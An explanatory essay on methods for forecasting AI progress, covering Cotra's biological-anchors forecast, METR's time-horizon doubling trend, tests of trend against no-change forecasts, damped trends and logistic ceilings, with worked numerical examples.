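Part of the problem is the choice of scale. Suppose the best score on a test of office work rises from 0.5% to 1% in a year. At half a percentage point a year, the score would take 178 more years to reach 90%. On the log-odds scale, it has gained 0.70 units, and at that rate it would reach 90% in just under ten years. But a better scale can't help when the score is zero, because the log-odds then have no slope to extend.

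Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do with some competence. For tasks that AI can't do, he recommends estimating how hard they are from what the human brain needs to do them.

### The brain as a benchmark

Forecasters used the brain this way long before modern AI. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, combined this estimate with the falling price of computing, and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

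Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI is a much more elaborate version. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast starts from an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP (computer arithmetic operations) per second. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much computation per second to run.

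The next step is to estimate how much computation training such a model would take with the methods of 2020. A low estimate is based on human childhood and education. A person has lived for about 10^9 seconds by age 30, and 10^9 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second = 10^24 FLOP. A very high estimate, about 10^41 FLOP, is the computation done by animal nervous systems over the whole of evolution.

Cotra put 65% of the weight on three versions of an estimate between these extremes. For these, she assumed a neural network about as large as the brain and calculated how much training it would need from how data needs grow with model size. The result depends heavily on how long the model must act before its performance can be measured, because learning from results that take months needs far more computation than learning from results that take seconds. Cotra also put 10% on an estimate based on the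 size of the human genome, 10% on one based on evolution and 5% on one based on a human lifetime. The remaining 10% covered the chance that none of these amounts of computation would be enough.

All of these requirements are fixed quantities. To get a date, Cotra extrapolated three trends and multiplied them:

effective computation = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms.

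A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and Cotra expected this to double every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

Here is a simplified version that uses 2.5 years for algorithms and leaves out the ceilings that Cotra put on each trend. By 2025, both the computation per dollar and the gain from algorithms have risen by a factor of 4, so the effective computation is

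10^9 × (4 × 10^17) × 4 = 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

It then doubles 1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 = 1.3 times a year. If training takes 10^34 FLOP, near the middle of Cotra's range, it becomes affordable in 2042. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Change to the simplified calculation | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2042 |
| Requirement 1,000 times lower | 2035 |
| Requirement 1,000 times higher | 2050 |
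| Algorithms halve the computation needed every 16 months | 2038 |
| Algorithms halve the computation needed every 8 months | 2032 |

A thousandfold error in the brain-based estimate of required computation moves the forecast date by about eight years, because effective computation grows so quickly. An error in the estimated pace of algorithmic progress can move it by ten years, so the date depends at least as much on the trends as on the biological anchor.

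Cotra's full calculation, which included the ceilings and the whole range of requirements, gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, though some summaries give a slightly later date. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. One reason was that AI might transform the world by automating AI research, which could be easier than automating most other work. Cotra said the changes came mainly from further thought and discussion, not from new events.

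### What went wrong with the forecast

Yudkowsky argued against the method in 2021, saying that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He cited the precedent of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky thought that when AI arrived would depend on algorithms nobody had discovered yet, and he expected it to arrive before 2050.

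Later reassessments found that most of Cotra's inputs had been roughly right, but that algorithms had improved much faster than expected. When Cotra was working on the forecast, the only study of algorithmic progress, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, had found that the computation needed for a certain level of image recognition halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models. Cotra's adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction, but using the original 16 months would still have given too late a date.

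This partly supports Yudkowsky, since algorithms were the weak point. But Cotra misjudged the speed of ordinary improvements to neural networks, and could have corrected the error by changing one number, without an unforeseen replacement for the whole approach.

Some critics suspect that social pressure also played a part, and that Cotra would have adjusted other inputs if the result had sounded too extreme. They point out that the 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none was simply a faster rate for algorithms, so there were evidently other ways to get an earlier date in 2020. But Cotra had only one study of algorithms to work from, and that lack of data is enough to explain much of the error. Claims about unconscious motives are also hard to test.

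Erdil instead uses the same benchmark to argue that AI developers lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. They have already trained models with more than 10^24 FLOP, the lifetime figure, and can match the brain's running speed and, for most tasks, its supply of data. Finding such an algorithm would take at most 10^45 FLOP, a physical limit on how much useful computation evolution could have done. Developers have used between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP so far, and Erdil expects that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030.

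If every power of ten between 10^30 and 10^45 is equally likely to be the amount needed, a thousandfold increase covers 3 of the 15, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more training. Reducing the upper limit to 10^41, Cotra's figure for evolution, would raise the 20% to 27%. Keeping the upper limit at 10^45 but starting from 10^26 would lower it to 16%.

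### Making an anchor less harmful

Every anchor needs a date. "The best FrontierMath score is 40.7%" was true at the end of 2025 but badly wrong by September 2026. Even people who run forecasting exercises can overlook this. The organizers of one survey, for example, gave their forecasters an out-of-date revenue figure. The date should be that of the underlying evidence. Acemoglu published in 2024, but his 20% figure for the share of tasks that language models could affect came from a 2023 study.

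It also helps to make the forecast twice, from anchors likely to be wrong in opposite directions. For AI, these could be what present systems do and what a skilled person does. Ideally a different person starts from each, because someone who has given one answer will probably anchor on it. The average isn't always better than both answers. In Klein and colleagues' replication, typical estimates of Everest's height were about 11,800 feet with the low anchor and 34,500 with the high one. Their average, 23,150 feet, is 20% too low, while the high-anchor estimate is 19% too high. But someone who had seen only the low-anchor answer would have been 59% too low without knowing it. A large gap between the two answers is a warning that the anchors are determining the forecast, and the forecaster should report both answers.

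Finally, the forecaster should write down each adjustment's size and reason. Cotra did this for algorithms, so critics could later find the mistake. Someone starting from Erdil's version of Acemoglu's calculation could write that they raised the share of tasks AI can affect from 20% to 50% because AI will learn new tasks, and the share worth automating from 23% to 60% because prices will fall. The estimate then rises from 0.8% to 0.5 × 0.6 × 17.6% = 5.3%. If AI turns out to affect only 25% of tasks, the forecaster can replace the 50% and get 2.6%.

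## Fitting a trend and testing it against no change

A forecaster who adjusts an anchor by its recent rate of change needs a good estimate of that rate and some reason to think the adjusted forecast will beat the unadjusted one. It may not if the data are few and noisy. METR's time horizon is a useful example of both problems, because METR publishes its data and several people have reanalysed them.

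### Estimating one model's horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which used 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about 3 seconds. Another, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.

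Each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. The following formula relates the chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)).

This is the S-shaped curve from the Epoch index, with the logarithm of human time in place of the benchmark's difficulty. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures.

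If those values are 5 hours and 0.86, the model should succeed at 93% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 21% of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The next step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line:

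log₂ h = a + b × date.

If the date is in days, b is the number of doublings per day and 1/b is the doubling time. For 12 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate barely changed the pace.

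A rough check uses only the first and last models in the series. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025. That 3,300-fold increase is 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days, or one every 193 days. This is a little faster than the fitted line because o3 was further above the trend than chance would easily explain. Fitting a line to all the models reduces the influence of one unusual model at either end.

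The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a test that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the trend line moves up but its slope, which determines the doubling time, stays the same. Even if METR's horizons were all ten times too long, the error would be 3.3 doublings, and a forecast based on a seven-month doubling time would be off by 23 months.

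### What the trend window does

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a revised set of 228 tasks, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because the earliest models kept their old estimates. The doubling times over shorter trend windows changed considerably. The table starts from a horizon of 5 hours in November 2025, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.5, and extends each trend by thirteen months:

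| Models in the trend window | Tasks | Doubling time | Forecast for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | Original | 7 months | 18 hours |
| 2023 onwards | Original | 5.4 months | 27 hours |
| 2023 onwards | Revised | 4.3 months | 41 hours |
| 2024 onwards | Original | 3.6 months | 61 hours |
| 2024 onwards | Revised | 2.9 months | 112 hours |

All five are first-order forecasts from the same starting point on the same scale, but the highest is six times the lowest. Doubling every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, would produce a forecast of 48 hours.

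Forecasts of when AI will reach a given horizon vary less than forecasts of its horizon on a given date, but the differences are still large. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 5 hours in November 2025, the horizon would reach 167 hours in October 2028 if it doubled every seven months, and in February 2027 if it doubled every 2.9 months.

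The revised tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering its early end and raising its late end. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR considers the revised set better overall, but thinks its mix of difficulty probably differs slightly from the original's. Part of the apparent acceleration between the March 2025 and January 2026 estimates therefore comes from measuring something slightly different.

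Estimates from single years vary even more. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. A few months later, *metr time horizons now 10x year* interpreted METR's revised estimates as a change from 3.3-fold to tenfold growth a year. The post also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR had already suggested in 2025 that the pace might have risen to one doubling every three to five months, but that estimate was based on only six models.

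A long window averages out more noise, but it may include years when developers built models differently. A forecaster can check for this by testing whether the recent trend also fits the earlier data. When Kwa and colleagues left out the shortest tasks and extended the 2023–2025 trend backwards, it agreed with the trend since 2019. That agreement was a good reason to use the long window in early 2025. By January 2026, the case for a faster recent pace was stronger, and a forecaster who used only the seven-month figure was ignoring it.

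### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra faced this choice on January 14, 2026, when she forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because the recent pace might be faster, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

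These figures contained a strong assumption about the doubling time. Going from 5 hours to 24 in thirteen months requires a doubling time of 5.7 months, and reaching 40 hours requires 4.3 months. Two weeks later, METR published 4.3 months as its main estimate for models since 2023. Cotra had given only a 20% chance to a doubling time shorter than that.

In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. The horizon then had to double only once more in ten months to reach Cotra's median. In March, Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. That guess implies that the horizon would double about every three months, starting from Opus 4.5.

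The 12-hour estimate alone was too uncertain to justify such a large revision, since its confidence interval stretched from almost no improvement on Opus 4.5 to far above Cotra's original range. Cotra relied more on what the model had done. METR's test had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

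The revised guess may be impossible to check, because METR's set had no tasks longer than 30 hours and Cotra expected her colleagues to struggle to create harder ones of the same kind. She also doubted that the time horizon would still be useful for work lasting several weeks, since people usually break such projects into shorter tasks that they can do separately.

### How errors in the measurements affect the trend

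In a March 2026 check of its own method, METR found that reasonable changes to the analysis usually lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive because it was closest to the limit of the test. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. The horizons of most other models changed by only 5% to 10%.

When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as solved, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record. The model had occasionally failed at very easy tasks, and the original formula could fit those failures only with a shallow curve, which falls to 50% later and so gives a longer horizon. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

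The human times are another source of error. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are therefore probably too high. Correcting for this might reduce the horizons of the best models by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

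These errors matter most when a trend is fitted to only the newest models, because the latest point has the greatest influence on a short trend and is also the least certain. If Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and Opus 4.6, two and a half months later, had one of 12 hours, the horizon was doubling every two months. If the second figure was really 7.2 hours, it was doubling about every five months.

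An error that affects all models equally doesn't cause this problem. METR's method, for example, ignores people who tried a task and failed, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler's reanalysis accounted for those attempts, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time hardly changed. Even an error that shifted every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, would move a forecast date by only about five months at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

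The doubling time is robust to errors in measuring how long people take, but it is more sensitive to the choice of tasks, which the reanalysis did not change. Replacing some of the tasks had shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, a larger change than any that ErnestScribbler found. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its horizons.

The trend since 2023 also starts among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes. Within that range, Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen found that longer tasks are hardly harder for AI. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 320, which is 6.5 doublings. The first 3.1 doublings brought the horizon to 30 minutes, so almost half of the measured progress occurred where a doubling may have been unusually easy.

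Another of Fithian and Nguyen's results makes this less damaging. They estimated each AI's ability directly from its successes and failures, and after they rescaled these abilities, the results almost coincided with METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore measure ability better than it measures hours. Someone who extends the line could be right about the pace of improvement but wrong about how long a task the future model could complete.

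METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, and Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially. But they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could change for longer tasks. Difficulty might hardly rise between tasks that take a human a day and tasks that take a week, or it might rise very steeply, and nobody can tell which from the current tasks.

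### When a trend beats no change

The time horizon has grown rapidly for years. For many other quantities, it's unclear whether there is a trend, so a forecaster needs a rule for deciding whether to use one.

In a random walk with drift, a quantity changes each period by a constant μ plus a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the quantity grows exponentially, the model applies to its logarithm. Over h periods, the quantity changes by μh plus the sum of h shocks. If the shocks are independent, the average squared size of their sum is σ²h, which is the lowest mean squared error any forecast can have.

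The no-change forecast also misses the drift, so its average squared error is

σ²h + μ²h².

The first-order forecast includes a drift, but the forecaster has to estimate it. The obvious estimate is the average change over the last m periods, which has an average squared error of σ²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by h, giving a total squared error of

σ²h + σ²h²/m.

The trend therefore has the smaller average error when μ² is greater than σ²/m, or

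|μ| > σ/√m.

With four past changes, the drift has to be more than half as large as a typical shock. With sixteen, a quarter is enough.

The rule doesn't depend on the horizon h, so looking further ahead changes how much better one forecast is but not which one is better. The rule assumes a constant slope. In the earlier example, the slope was falling steadily, which is why a straight line was more accurate than no change after one year but less accurate after three. You can use the rule to judge whether there is enough evidence of a trend, but not to predict when the trend will end.

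It also requires the true values of μ and σ, but a forecaster has only estimates. In Steinhardt's deportation figures, the last three yearly changes as of the end of 2006 were increases of 29,567, 5,766 and 34,543. Their average is 23,292 and their standard deviation is about 15,400. Dividing the standard deviation by √3 gives a threshold of 8,900, so the average change was 2.6 times the threshold. The trend forecast for 2008 was indeed much more accurate than the no-change forecast.

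At the end of 2016, the last three changes were falls of 27,042 and 79,571 and a rise of 6,559. The average was a fall of 33,351, which is 1.3 times the threshold of 25,100, so the rule again selected the trend forecast. This time the no-change forecast was far more accurate.

The 2016 result was weaker evidence than it looked. If the shocks follow a bell curve and there is no drift, three changes will give a ratio above 1 in 42% of cases, at least 1.3 in 31%, and at least 2.6 in 12%. A forecaster with only three changes should look for a ratio well above 1, or an independent reason to expect a trend, such as a known cause.

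The time horizon trend easily passes the test against no change. On METR's revised tasks, the record rose during 2025 from 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 121 (o3), 214 (GPT-5) and 320 (Opus 4.5). These increases are 1.01, 0.82 and 0.58 doublings, and their average of 0.80 is more than six times the threshold of 0.12. This calculation treats the releases as evenly spaced, which they weren't. Records can also only go up, so even a random series would show a rising record for a while. But the horizons had been rising for six years, so luck is a very poor explanation.

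A more direct test is to forecast from an earlier date. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had just set the record of 60 minutes. A seven-month doubling time would have given 146 minutes for November. The actual record was 320 minutes, so the trend forecast was too low by a factor of 2.2, and a forecast of no change was too low by a factor of 5.3. A four-month doubling time would have given 285 minutes, but few people had a good reason to choose it at the time.

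### Testing the rule on technology costs

Farmer and Lafond tested first-order forecasts on a much wider set of data in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift for 53 technologies, including solar panels, chemicals and computer hardware. For each past year, they estimated the drift from the last five yearly changes, using only data available by then, and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened.

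Their formula for the error is the one above, σ²(h + h²/m). The second term matters more at longer horizons. The two terms are equal when h equals m, as in a five-year forecast based on five years of changes. At h = 20 and m = 5, the second term is four times the first. The error then comes mainly from not knowing the slope, so a longer window would help if the pace has been constant.

When Farmer and Lafond divided the errors by each technology's volatility, the results for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. Someone with little data on one technology can therefore borrow the pattern of errors from the others. However, the errors were larger than the simple formula predicted. The shocks weren't independent, since a year of unusually fast improvement tended to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond had to allow for this to get realistic ranges.

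A strong trend requires little data. Solar panel costs, for example, had fallen by roughly 10% a year, with yearly shocks of roughly 15%. The drift is greater than σ/√m when m is more than (15/10)², or 2.25, so three yearly changes would be enough if the forecaster knew these values. But the study may make trends look more dependable than they are, because Farmer and Lafond left out technologies whose costs showed no significant improvement. A forecaster partway through a series doesn't know whether that technology will be one of those that improved.

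### What forecasting competitions found

Forecasting competitions avoid that selection by including series of many kinds. In the M4 competition, participants forecast 100,000 series, mostly from business, economics and demography. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that only one of the six pure machine-learning entries was more accurate than a no-change forecast adjusted for seasonality.

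The organisers also ran several standard methods for comparison. One of them, Holt's method, estimates the current level and slope, giving more weight to recent data, and extends the slope indefinitely. Another is the damped trend, which Gardner and McKenzie introduced in 1985. It starts with the same kind of slope but makes each future step smaller than the last. If the present slope is b and the damping factor is φ, a number between 0 and 1, the forecast h steps ahead is

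current level + b(φ + φ² + … + φ^h).

With φ equal to 1 this is an ordinary trend, and with φ equal to 0 it is a no-change forecast. These were the results for all 100,000 series:

| Method | Average percentage error | Error compared with the series' past changes |
|---|---|---|
| No change, adjusted for seasons | 13.6% | 1.91 |
| Holt's undamped trend | 13.8% | 1.77 |
| Damped trend | 12.7% | 1.68 |

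The last column shows the error divided by the average size of the past changes in each series, so that series with large and small movements count equally. The undamped trend was 7% better than the no-change forecast on this measure, but slightly worse on the percentage measure. The damped trend was the best of the three on both.

Damping helps partly because real trends often fade, and partly because it reduces the effect of any error in the estimated slope b on the forecast. If the drift equals the threshold σ/√m, the full trend and no change are equally accurate on average, and adding half the estimated trend is more accurate than either.

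For the time horizon, the amount of damping matters as much as the trend window. Suppose the horizon is 5 hours and is now doubling every four months. The undamped forecast for thirteen months ahead is 48 hours. A damping factor of 0.98 a month lowers it to 36 hours, and a factor of 0.9 lowers it to 16. A factor of 0.9 also implies that the horizon will never exceed 24 hours, because all future growth adds up to only 2.25 doublings.

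A forecaster should therefore estimate φ from how trends of the same kind have behaved, rather than copy a value that worked on sales figures. Most M4 series had much weaker trends than those in AI, and participants forecast at most 18 months ahead for monthly data and six years ahead for yearly data. The competition is good evidence against extending a doubtful trend at full strength, but weaker evidence for heavily damping one that has lasted six years.

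### Seeing trends in noise

People who extend a series by eye often see a trend where there is none. In *Betting on Trends* (1993), De Bondt analysed tens of thousands of forecasts of share prices and exchange rates. People without financial expertise expected recent price movements to continue. Past movements in such prices are a very poor guide to future ones, and a forecast of no change is usually hard to improve on.

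In *Overreaction in Expectations* (2023), Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues found a related error. They showed participants computer-generated series, so the best possible forecast was known. Participants gave too much weight to the latest value, especially when the series quickly returned to its average and when they had to forecast further ahead. In those cases, a zeroth-order forecast based on the long-run average would have been better than one based on the latest value.

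Participants in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments made the opposite mistake with exponential growth, extending it by far too little. Telling people to be bolder or more cautious can't correct both errors. Calculating the average change and comparing it with σ/√m is a better safeguard, especially if the forecaster chooses the trend window before seeing what each window would predict.

Language models can make these errors too. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024), Chen, Green and colleagues gave models past share returns and asked for forecasts. The models put too much weight on recent performance, much as people do, although short-term returns tended to reverse. A language model asked to continue a short series may therefore make the same mistake as the forecaster, so its agreement is weak evidence that the trend is real.

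## Judging how long a trend will last

Damping assumes that a trend will fade gradually, but some trends stop abruptly and others speed up. Past values often can't show which will happen, so a forecaster also has to ask what keeps the trend going and what could stop it.

### Hard limits

Some quantities have a limit that nothing can push them past, such as the number of people a virus can infect. If the quantity now stands at x, doubles every d days and can't exceed K, the trend has to end within

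d × log₂(K/x) days.

*Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* uses this kind of limit for Covid. Starting from 300 cases, the total could double only 24.6 times before reaching the world population of 7.8 billion. At 4.5 days per doubling, everyone on Earth would have caught the virus within 111 days. That didn't happen, so growth must have slowed earlier. The limit needn't be precise, because if only a tenth of the world's population could catch the virus, growth would have had to stop just 15 days sooner.

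Training compute can't outgrow the world's spending on hardware. Steinhardt calculated that the tenfold yearly growth of 2012 to 2018 could continue for at most six or seven years before one experiment used up the world's hardware budget. In early 2022 he guessed that the trend would last four more years.

Whether Steinhardt was right depends on which trend he meant. Google's PaLM, which held the record when he updated his notes in 2022, took 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Companies now rarely publish such figures, but a rough guess based on Anthropic's supply of computing power is that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, took about 10^27 FLOP. If it is correct, compute grew about 4.5-fold a year over the four years, so tenfold growth had ended before Steinhardt made his guess, but rapid growth did last. Extrapolating from PaLM to 2026 gives a figure 25 times too high at tenfold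 growth a year, and 25 times too low at the twofold growth he calculated from the two latest record-holders.

Growth of 4.5-fold a year would take nine to eleven years to reach the limit that tenfold annual growth would reach in six or seven. Companies may run short of money sooner. *metr time horizons now 10x year* points out that further scaling after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

A hard limit gives only the latest date by which a trend must end. Tesla's revenue grew by around 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that rate it would have exceeded half of the US economy by 2035. Steinhardt guessed in early 2022 that this trend would last five more years. Revenue grew by 51% in 2022, but by only 19% in 2023 and 1% in 2024, when it equaled about 0.3% of the US economy.

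When no limit is close, the age of the trend gives a rough starting point. Laplace's rule of succession can treat each year as a trial in which the trend might end. The chance that a trend n years old will last another k years is then

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1).

In early 2022, the growth in training compute was ten years old, so its chance of lasting four more years was 11/15, or 73%. Tesla's growth was six years old and had a 58% chance of lasting five more. These figures leave out everything a forecaster knows about chips or cars. They are also too high for a trend that people noticed only because it had recently grown unusually fast.

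### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Many growing quantities slow down as they approach a limit, a pattern that Steinhardt calls saturation. The usual model is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. If E is the value that exponential growth would have reached and K is the ceiling, the logistic curve is at

E/(1 + E/K).

While E is much smaller than K, the denominator is close to 1 and the two curves are almost the same. The table shows how they separate for a quantity that initially doubles every four months:

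| Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | Logistic, as a share of the ceiling | Logistic below exponential by | Time until the logistic is halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 1% | 27 months |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9% | 13 months |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 4 months |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The curve stops getting steeper and starts to level off at the halfway point, which is called the inflection point. Thirteen months earlier, the logistic curve is 9% below the exponential. Suppose AI's time horizon had a ceiling of 100 hours. When exponential growth would have brought it to 10 hours, logistic growth would have brought it to 9.1 hours. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody could have seen the difference.

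The forecaster therefore has to get the ceiling from another source. For a benchmark score, it is 100%, or a little less if some questions have errors. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% is a straight line on the log-odds scale, which is why that scale worked for FrontierMath. The time horizon has no obvious ceiling, so a forecaster who fits an S-shaped curve to it has to estimate one from the data.

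### A forecast that AI would level off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The best-fitting curve had its inflection point on June 6, 2025, eight months before they published. Its average squared error was one-twelfth that of METR's exponential.

METR had also tried an S-shaped curve, and found an inflection point far in the future. Such a curve is nearly exponential over the next few years, so METR used the simpler exponential. The exponential also fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

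The two groups got different inflection points largely because they measured errors differently. METR measured them on a logarithmic scale, where mistaking 2 seconds for 4 is as bad as mistaking 2 hours for 4. Ge and colleagues measured them in units of time. On that scale, a curve could miss GPT-2's two seconds by a factor of 50 and add almost nothing to the total error, so the fit depended mainly on the last few models. METR's approach makes more sense for deciding whether growth has been exponential since 2019, because it uses all of the data. But a long, steady history can make a recent slowdown harder to detect.

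Ge and colleagues also gave a reason to expect a plateau. They modelled the horizon as the product of the basic language model's ability and the added benefit of "reasoning" before answering, each following its own S-shaped curve. They estimated that the first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the second would do so in June 2026. When one technology takes over from another like this, total progress can look exponential for years, but it ends if no new breakthrough arrives. Their forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

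As evidence for this model, Ge and colleagues compared it with a version in which both abilities grow exponentially, and the S-shaped version had a much smaller error. But the exponential version's error was also eight times that of METR's plain exponential, which is a special case of it. This can't happen if both curves are fitted to the same data by minimising the error used to compare them. Ge and colleagues instead fitted their two-part models to successes and failures on individual tasks, then judged them by errors in the horizon. They acknowledged that such comparisons weren't fair, that their models had more parameters, and that they had tested them only on the data used for fitting. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

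New measurements soon contradicted the simple S-shaped curve. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the best mid-2025 models' horizons of about two hours on the original tasks imply a ceiling of around four hours. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, although the confidence interval extended well below four. Ge and colleagues didn't include that model. Opus 4.6 followed within weeks at about 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval was above the ceiling. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported on February 25 that the trend was speeding up.

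The two-part model lasted longer because it predicted no plateau until the summer. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. So the plateau had not appeared on tasks that a computer can check. Defenders of the model could reply that another breakthrough must have happened, but to make the forecast testable, they would have needed to say in February what would count as a breakthrough.

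### Predicting a limit that doesn't arrive

Steinhardt suspects that most people underestimate how long trends last. The best-known example is the International Energy Agency's record of projecting solar power. Its 2010 *World Energy Outlook* projected, in its main scenario, that the world would have about 180 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. The world reached that total around the beginning of 2015 and had roughly 2,200 gigawatts by the end of 2024.

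At the end of 2010 the total was about 40 gigawatts, of which 17 were new that year. It had grown eightfold in five years. Here is how the agency's figure compares with some simple forecasts:

| Forecast for the end of 2024 | Gigawatts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency, main scenario | 180 | 12 times too low |
| Another 17 gigawatts every year | 278 | 8 times too low |
| Another eightfold rise every five years | about 13,500 | 6 times too high |
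| The same rise, with growth damped by 5% a year | about 2,300 | about 4% too high |

The agency's scenario required yearly installations to fall to an average of 10 gigawatts, so even a forecast of no change would have been more accurate. Later editions started from the new, higher total but still showed yearly installations staying roughly flat. The agency says its scenarios show the consequences of governments' policies and aren't forecasts. Many people used them as forecasts anyway, and policies kept changing as panels became cheaper.

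The exponential trend was also badly wrong, though its error was smaller. Growth slowed from about 52% a year before 2010 to an average of 33% afterwards. This fits Steinhardt's view that growth often slows without flattening out, so an S-shaped curve may be a poor choice. The damped forecast is nearly perfect only because its damping factor was chosen with hindsight. In 2010, a forecaster could have justified anything from light to much heavier damping.

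Limits that seem fixed can also move. *Generalizing from One Trend* gives the example of the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve during the 1970s because population was outgrowing the food supply. Population grew even more than he expected, but he had underestimated food production, which grew faster than population, and the average person ate more. A forecaster could make the same mistake with AI by extending the demand for training data or electricity while assuming that the supply will stay fixed.

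The essay uses this failure to warn against relying on one trend. A commenter replied that simple trend projections had done better than pundits in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic forecasts. Both points can be true, because a pundit may pick one dramatic trend, while a systematic forecaster extends every series in the same way.

### How often trends jump

A trend can also end with a sudden jump. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports a search for such jumps by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group examined 37 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. Ten events were clearly worth more than a century of progress on at least one measure. They included the first nuclear weapons, which increased the energy released per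 kilogram of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph, which replaced ships for sending messages.

AI Impacts found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but some of the trends covered centuries, so the chance of a large jump in any given year was small. AI Impacts also looked for trends where a jump seemed likely, so the proportion would be lower for technologies in general.

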